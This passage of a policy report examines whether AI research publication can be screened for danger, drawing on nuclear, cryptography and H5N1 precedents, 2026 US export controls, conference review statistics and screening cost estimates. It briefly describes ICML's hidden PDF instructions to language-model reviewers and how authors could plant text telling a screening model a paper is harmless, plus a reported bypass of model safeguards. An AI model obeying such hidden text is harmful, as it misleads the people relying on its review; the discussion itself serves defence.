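Controls on software had more effect. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, so American companies sold foreigners weaker versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad in 1991, prosecutors investigated him for three years without charging him. His supporters printed the program as a book, which they could legally export, and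 people in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

The government dropped most of these controls in 2000. They had probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary software, as the NSA wanted, but they also did lasting damage. Many web servers kept accepting the weak export versions meant for foreigners, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them, which put users in every country at risk.

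### The H5N1 papers, 2011–2012

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had funded both groups, and in December its biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the groups' papers without the details needed to repeat the work.

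The journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the missing details to public-health researchers who needed them. The officials never found a workable one, partly because of export and freedom-of-information laws. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. The papers came out in May and June, so the dispute delayed them by about half a year.

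The dispute over publishing bird flu experiments affected the research more than the papers. Flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days and ended up stopping for a year. The US government later adopted rules for reviewing such work before funding it, and from 2014 to 2017 it stopped paying for some of the riskiest experiments. Stopping an experiment before it starts is much easier than withholding the results once reviewers, editors and conference audiences know about them.

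### How those fields compare with AI

The sizes below are rough, but the differences are large enough that this hardly matters.

| Field | People and institutions | Scarce materials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1940 | A few dozen laboratories | Uranium, very pure graphite or heavy water, and later huge factories |
| Hydrogen bombs, 1979 | Government weapons laboratories in five countries | Plutonium or enriched uranium, and special fuel |
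| Cryptography, late 1970s | Perhaps a few hundred people outside government | None beyond a computer |
| H5N1 transmission, 2011 | Two groups with results, and a few dozen laboratories able to do similar work | Virus samples and a high-security laboratory |
| AI, 2024 | About 420,000 English-language articles a year, from thousands of institutions | None for most papers, but many advanced chips for a frontier model |

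Most AI research is like cryptography, but with far more researchers. Anyone in the field with a laptop can repeat or improve on many published ideas, and there are too many journals, conferences and websites for a committee like Breit's to manage. The nuclear precedents apply better to controlling the chips that frontier models need.

The physicists Breit relied on were also motivated by fear of a common enemy. AI researchers disagree about whether there is an emergency, and many of them live in rival countries.

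### New American measures

In 2026 the US government adopted or considered measures that apply to models, chips and research partnerships, but none requires permission to publish an ordinary AI paper.

| Measure | What it reaches | Effect on papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Access to two models | None |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, among others | None |
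| Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in June 2026 | Use of controlled technology over the internet | None directly |
| Pentagon and National Science Foundation funding rules | Research with listed foreign organisations | May prevent some joint papers |

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The company couldn't quickly separate foreigners from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries could use the models, according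 to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted approved organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5, though Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls stayed for everyone else. He lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Nobody has shown publicly that the order kept the models from a foreign spy agency, so it's hard to say what it achieved beyond Anthropic's promises.

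The order's legal basis is uncertain. Commerce often sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular sales, such as chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered foreigners everywhere. The order also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely wasn't one. A customer with employees in Canada sued. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

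Mayer Brown points out that the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power. The bill could settle whether BIS can control remote access to models as well as chips, but it wouldn't affect the exemption for published information. Under that exemption, a developer might be able to post dangerous weights for anyone to download without a licence, while a company that sold supervised access to the same model needed one.

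In November BIS extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each.

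A company below that limit could still train a model like DeepSeek-R1. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them would perform about 2.6 × 10²² a day and could finish the training in about five months. Current frontier models take much more computation to train, so the rule should slow down the companies trying to match them.

The same rule tightened control of chips but abolished the unused export category for closed weights, which was the only category written specifically for AI weights. It also narrowed the old policy on cloud computing without entirely overturning it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

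### Limits on working together

The US government can also restrict who does research with whom. Such restrictions affect the exchange of skills and unpublished data, which finished papers often leave out.

Congress has used the exception in Directive 189 to restrict research collaboration. According to the Association of American Universities, the 2025 defence act barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions, and the 2026 act extended the ban. Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* explains that the Pentagon now draws on 13 lists instead of four, and that the ban also covers using equipment from a listed organisation. The Pentagon says that writing a paper together is not enough on its own to disqualify a proposal, because international collaboration helps science.

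Universities may be more cautious than the rules require. Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that in October 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, and that institutions responded by cutting some of those ties.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, plans a similar ban in the 2027 financial year. *Protecting American Innovation* (Keiser, 2026) also describes a system for checking the security risks of proposals before NSF funds them. NSF first tried it on quantum research in 2025 and expanded it the next year. Like the reviews that followed the H5N1 dispute, these checks happen before there is anything to publish.

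Supporters of these limits also count papers. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* cites about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved Chinese organisations, over 700 of them with partners linked to China's defence industry. This count is much better evidence than a world total because it identifies the partners. But it doesn't show what those partners learned that they couldn't have read in the finished papers. Finding that out would require looking at the projects themselves, and the Pentagon has promised to assess selected cases.

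### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI that people sell or make available, but largely leaves research alone. It exempts models developed solely for scientific research and most testing before a model reaches the market. Developers that release very large models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce the risks even if the weights are open. A professor can still publish a new training method without notifying EU regulators.

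European export law may reach further. It exempts basic scientific research, but the Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before sending the H5N1 paper to *Science*. A court sided with the government in 2013, but a higher court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015. European researchers therefore can't be sure the exemption would cover a paper with an obvious harmful use.

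China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt institutions that only do research. Other Chinese rules do apply to researchers. Since December 2023, outside experts have had to do a second check of the ethics reviews for some projects, including those on algorithms that can sway public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that could endanger people. China also restricts exports of some AI technologies, such as methods for recommending content to individual users.

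The Chinese rule closest to a ban on publishing dangerous findings concerns software flaws. Since 2021, researchers in China have generally had to wait for a fix before making a flaw public, and they can't give the details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Companies must report flaws in their products to the government within two days. The waiting period resembles the secrecy that PHP's maintainers chose in 2026. But the duty to report gives the Chinese government knowledge of unfixed flaws, and Western security researchers suspect that the state's hackers use them.

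## Reviewing research when there are hundreds of thousands of papers

Screening every AI paper for danger would take far less work than reviewing the submissions to one large AI conference. If the screen rarely raised false alarms, three or four full-time people could examine everything it flagged among 300,000 papers a year. It would be harder to agree on which papers are dangerous, screen them before their authors post them, and get every country to take part. No one does the whole job, although several groups do parts of it.

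### Who checks AI research now

Funders can prevent a risky project most easily, because they can ask about it before the work begins. For example, the US National Science Foundation now checks some proposals for security risks. But public funders have no say over research that companies pay for themselves.

American universities have review boards for studies that involve people. Most AI projects don't involve any, so the boards never see them. Under federal rules, a board weighing a study's risks also shouldn't count the long-range effects of applying the results. It could ask whether volunteers had agreed to test a hacking tool, but it wouldn't be responsible for considering what criminals might later do with the tool.

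Stanford University tried to fill this gap by making a wider review a condition of some Stanford HAI grants. Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the review panel had considered 41 proposals in its first year, and that harmful uses of the research were among its most common concerns. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% thought the process had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging, but the scheme was small, and researchers hoping for another grant may have been reluctant to criticize the review.

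Companies can review all their own research, including work they never publish, but they have interests to protect. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo was meant to preserve a competitive edge. In 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics, and that managers had asked some authors to avoid portraying its technology negatively. Reviewers inside a company may be the best people to spot dangerous methods, but their employer's interests may keep them from judging embarrassing research fairly.

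Conferences have the most visible checks. At NeurIPS, an ordinary reviewer who is worried about a paper can flag it. According to NeurIPS, in 2021 ethics reviewers then joined the discussion of the paper and gave the authors feedback. In a later year, reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions (3.8%), and 396 people served as ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2023).

Few of those flags were about dangerous capabilities. In the main track, reviewers flagged 122 papers over discrimination, bias or fairness and 91 over privacy and security. They flagged 76 papers, or 0.6% of the track's 12,345 submissions, over inappropriate uses and impact, the category closest to misuse. ICML's list of concerns has a similar emphasis, including systems that infer workers' emotions or use biometric data to guess people's religion. Fraud and plagiarism go straight to the program chairs.

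The overall share of papers flagged had been higher in 2022, at 4.4%, and NeurIPS interpreted the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But the form had also changed to require main-track reviewers to name a specific concern, and they had not named one for 80 of the 362 main-track papers flagged the year before.

Papers often appear first on preprint sites, which do the least checking. Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that a submission is scholarly and in the right category, but they don't review its results. The biology site bioRxiv does screen for material that could threaten health or biosecurity. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section responded to the volume of submissions by no longer accepting surveys and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review elsewhere. Lin and colleagues had found a growing number of authors who posted more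 than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators.

### Ninety thousand submissions

Four of the largest AI conferences received almost 90,000 submissions between them in less than a year:

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| AAAI 2026, main track | 23,680 | 4,167 | 18% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |
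| ICML 2026, main track | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

There are fewer different papers than submissions, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. ICML (2026) received about twice as many submissions as the year before, for which Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,107. It's unlikely that machine learning researchers made twice as many discoveries in a year.

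Conferences have had to recruit reviewers on a similar scale. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 20,518 reviewers for the main track and warns that recruiting so many makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle a paper. ICLR (2026) needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, or about four each.

Some of the growth comes from individual researchers writing more papers. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of papers per AI professor at leading conferences doubled in a decade to more than 4.5 a year, over twice the rate in other parts of computer science. The organisers of ICML also complain of "thinly sliced contributions", which are large batches of papers with small variations on one theme (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML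 2026 Peer Review*). They think generative AI has made the problem worse.

Several conferences have responded by limiting submissions. For 2027, ICLR will allow at most 20 submissions from any author, and only one from an author who has never published at a major conference in the field. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* set the limit at 25, and at one for papers on which no author has enough experience to review. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, has gone further. Under its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), each submission must either come with a qualified person to help with reviewing or enter a lottery for any spare places.

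ACL Rolling Review adopted the policy after receiving about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Some of those roughly 6,500 papers were outright spam. Others may be evidence that new people are learning to do AI research, as the better version of the volume argument holds, but the policy doesn't give a number for either group.

The new limits could reduce the number of conference papers without affecting what anyone can do. A researcher with 30 papers can send 20 to ICLR and post the other 10 on arXiv.

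### Rules for machine-written papers and reviews

Conferences have different rules on whether authors may use AI to write. The 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS required authors to write the text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that authors will have to disclose such use and take full responsibility for the result.

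A ban on machine-written papers is hard to enforce because the result depends on how the detector is set up. NeurIPS (2026) used a commercial detector, Pangram, which divides a paper into passages and scores it by the share that looks machine-written. When the passages were 250 to 350 words long, 42.7% of the position papers scored at least 90%, but only 12.7% did when the passages were about 100 words long. The organisers used the stricter test, combined it with other evidence such as authors' declarations, and rejected 178 of 969 submissions. For another 123, they asked for proof that the authors had done the writing.

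The detector probably detected real AI-written text. Every paper from FAccT's 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT came out, scored below 50%. In samples from NeurIPS's datasets and evaluations track, the share of papers scoring at least 90% rose from 0.8% in 2025 to 9.3% in 2026.

Invented references are easier to prove. ICLR used software to look up every reference in each submission, but the software often made mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. So at least three people checked each paper it flagged, and ICLR rejected those that cited work that didn't exist.

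Some reviewers use AI too, even after agreeing not to. For ICML 2026, the organisers put an instruction in each paper's PDF, hidden from human readers, for language models to include two randomly chosen phrases in their reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews written with AI by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to these reviewers.

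Many other reviewers probably broke the rules without being caught. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help admitted a use that the rules didn't allow (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The ban may not have mattered much. When ICML randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies, the policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions.

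These experts broke a rule they had accepted, in a field where they could lose a publication as a penalty. A system that relied on authors to declare their own dangerous findings would have the same weakness.

Some researchers can't explain the papers they submit, a problem no detector would catch. At the journal TMLR, editor Nihar Shah picked ten submissions headed for rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their work, according to the TMLR blog. Ten papers chosen this way can't show how common the problem is, but a paper is poor evidence that its authors have gained a skill if they don't understand it.

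### A screening calculation

Suppose that one organisation screened the world's AI papers for dangerous content before publication. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the costs work, and nobody has measured most of them:

- Researchers write 300,000 AI papers a year, which is within the range of current counts.
- One in 10,000 is hazardous, so there are 30 hazardous papers.
- Software reads every paper and picks out 95% of the hazardous ones.
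- It also wrongly picks out 1% of the harmless ones.
- A person spends two hours on each paper that the software picks out.
- A full-time reviewer works 1,700 hours a year.

The software would find 0.95 × 30, or about 28, of the hazardous papers. It would also wrongly flag 0.01 × 299,970, or about 3,000, of the others. Examining all the flagged papers would take about 6,000 hours, a year's work for three or four people. The table shows how this changes with a worse screen or none.

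| | 1% wrongly flagged | 10% wrongly flagged | People read everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers to examine | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Hours a year | 6,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| Full-time reviewers | 3 to 4 | 35 | About 350 |

If we also assume that each ICLR review took three hours, reviewers spent about 228,000 hours on that one conference. The good screen would take less than 3% of that time, and the bad one about a quarter. Even if three people checked every paper, as ICLR did with suspicious references, the good screen would need only 11 staff.

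The reviewing time depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms. If hazardous papers were ten times as common, the hours would rise by less than 10%. An increase to 500,000 papers would raise the hours by two thirds, to about 10,000, which is the work of six people working full time. A government could afford this, and the growth in papers wouldn't change that for a long time.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is plausible, since NeurIPS reviewers in 2023 flagged only 0.6% of main-track papers over inappropriate uses or impact. But the reviewers had already read the papers closely for another purpose, and nobody knows how many hazardous papers they missed.

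The 95% figure is much harder to defend. Testing the software requires a collection of papers known to be hazardous, and in this example only 30 appear each year. If the software caught 28 of 30, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99%. The papers it misses in use might also involve new kinds of danger that nobody thought to include in the test.

Human reviewers would make mistakes too. Only about one in 106 of the papers that reached them would be hazardous, and it's difficult to stay alert through a hundred false alarms. If they recognised 80% of the hazardous papers and wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless ones, they would block 23 hazardous papers and 60 harmless ones.

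Authors could also trick the software. ICML's hidden instructions worked more than 80% of the time on most of the language models its organisers tested. An author could similarly hide text in a paper telling a screening model that the paper is harmless. Screeners could defend against this by giving the model only the text a person can see, but an author could also try to get a paper through by describing the work in duller words.

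### Definitions, timing and borders

The calculation assumes that every paper is either hazardous or not. Biologists have had some success with lists. Under a 2012 US policy, officials looked for seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous germs and toxins, and a reviewer could check for these without predicting the future. AI has no such list, and many of its methods are equally useful for good and bad purposes. A paper on making models better at finding software flaws could help people repair PHP or attack it.

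Reviewers would often disagree about which papers are dangerous. In 2021, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees, and they reached different decisions on about 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Those committees were judging quality, which academics have far more practice at than judging danger. After the same conference, the organisers of its ethics review were still looking for ways to get ethics reviewers to agree on what counts as an ethical problem.

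Timing is an even bigger problem for conferences. In its *ethical review recommendations*, ACL, the main association for research on language processing, advises that ethics review needs at least two to three weeks. By then the paper may have been on arXiv for months. Rejecting it would deny the authors a conference publication, but anyone who wanted the method would already have it.

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to deal with this by making six recommendations for responsible publication. It advised researchers to disclose more about their work and its possible effects, and to make it normal to discuss what could go wrong. It advised people who run laboratories to consider the consequences earlier in a project and to praise staff who identify harmful ones. It advised conferences and journals to consider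 a paper's possible effects in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that seem risky.

The most useful advice is to start reviewing earlier. A laboratory head who hears about a risky idea at the planning stage can change the project, whereas a conference reviewer can only object to the results. But the recommendations are voluntary, so they work best on people who are already careful.

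To catch every dangerous paper in time, all papers would have to be screened before they went online. Sites like arXiv would have to screen them or hold them until someone else had. An author who didn't want to wait could post the paper on a personal website. To prevent that, a government would need the power to license publication, which American courts would almost certainly reject.

Other countries would also have to agree. American authors contribute to about 14% of English-language AI articles. If hazardous papers were spread evenly, a screen that covered only those authors would apply to about four of the 30. It might apply to more, because so many leading companies are American. But those companies already keep much of their most sensitive work secret, so the most worrying papers might come from elsewhere.

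### Checking fewer things more carefully

It makes more sense to concentrate on the few places where dangerous capabilities first appear or become easy to copy. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. The 6,000 hours that reviewers would spend mostly on the good screen's false alarms would allow 63 hours for each of those models. That isn't enough to test a model thoroughly, but it is much more than the two hours reviewers would spend on a paper about one.

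| Where to check | What a check could stop | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every paper | Dangerous methods, if the check came before posting | Models, software and secret work |
| Frontier developers | New capabilities before the public gets them | Groups that catch up later |
| Releases of weights | Copies that nobody can recall | Theft and distillation |
| Sensitive datasets | Models trained for a particular dangerous task | Data that is already public |
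| Computing power | Very large training runs | Methods that need few chips |
| Funding | Risky projects before they start | Work that companies pay for |

Each of these checks has a large gap, but the gaps differ. A company that needs no public money still needs chips. Someone who needs few chips because they start from another developer's model depends on that developer to release the weights. Checking every paper would catch some of what the other checks miss, such as a new training method from a small university group, but it would also delay a lot of harmless research.

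Sensitive data may be the most promising place for new controls, at least in biology. In February 2026, a group of researchers proposed in the journal *Science* five security levels for biological data, similar to those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Most data would stay open to everyone. The strictest rules would apply to new data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, and only approved researchers could use it. This approach, in which checks on users get stricter as the material gets riskier, is called tiered access.

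Tiered access to data avoids some of the problems of screening papers. Few laboratories can produce the data that would be restricted, and they often depend on public funding, so a funder could require access controls before an experiment began. The data is also more clearly connected to harm than a general AI method is. Researchers could still publish their findings while keeping the full dataset restricted.

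AI developers can also leave such data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viruses that infect people. They could do this because the genetic sequences were public. That is a good argument for restricting new data of this kind, though it's too late to restrict much of the data that already exists.

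Tiered access could still fail, as selective sharing did in the H5N1 dispute. Those running it would need to decide before the next outbreak who qualifies and how quickly they can be approved. A scientist in a poor country whose hospitals are seeing a new virus might need the data most and have the least chance of passing the checks.

### Publication data as a warning signal

Papers can still give early warning of a danger if analysts follow particular subjects. For example, MIRI worries that training a model across scattered groups of chips would help people evade inspectors. If the number of papers on this rose from 50 to 100 in a year, an analyst who followed the subject would notice immediately, but the extra 50 would increase a total of 420,000 papers by only about 0.01%.

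Growth rates differ greatly between subjects. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the number of AI articles grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, while the number on robotics grew by 54% and the number on AI safety by 315%. ETO's Map of Science divides research into about 86,000 clusters, each small enough for an analyst to read its main papers. The current version of ETO's *Research Almanac* has separate pages for biology, cybersecurity, and chip design and manufacturing, three subjects that someone worried about proliferation would want to follow.

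Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tested whether such data can predict which subjects will take off. They analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. A subject got a warning if it met four conditions:

- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its number of papers had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
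- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between five and 300 papers a year.

They set these thresholds with data up to 2021 and applied them to 223 subjects in 2022. By 2025, 30 of those subjects had at least tripled. The method had given warnings for 71 subjects, including 19 of the 30. Picking 71 subjects at random would have found about ten of the 30 on average, so the method was roughly twice as good as chance. It still gave nearly three false warnings for each correct one, and it missed the other 11 subjects. One of these was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which was too old to count as new.

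This method would be useful for deciding what to read, but someone would still have to read the papers, because a popular subject isn't necessarily dangerous. Its warnings for 2025 included video generation and systems that look up documents before answering. Khanbayov and Kurban found 126 subjects that met all four conditions that year, and a specialist would have to decide which of them could help someone do serious harm.

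Paper counts can also lag behind capabilities. At the five conferences, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models until 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in 2020, so most of the surge came after the capability that caused it. Conference papers also take months to get through review, so analysts who wanted the earliest signal would have to use preprints and accept that more of them were worthless.

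Machine-written papers will also make topic counts less reliable. The number of papers on a fashionable subject could appear to triple because a few hundred people asked a language model to write about it. Analysts could reduce this problem by counting research groups instead of papers, or by counting only papers whose code other people have downloaded and run. Neither method works well for finding a group that wants to hide.

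To detect secret research, analysts would need to look for missing papers, as Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 when he noticed the absence of papers on fission. They could list the leading researchers on a sensitive subject and check each year whether they were still publishing and where they worked. Most of those who stopped would have an ordinary reason, such as a new job at a company that doesn't publish. But if five specialists in the same subject stopped in the same year, it would be worth finding out why, even though the world's total would fall by only a couple of dozen papers.
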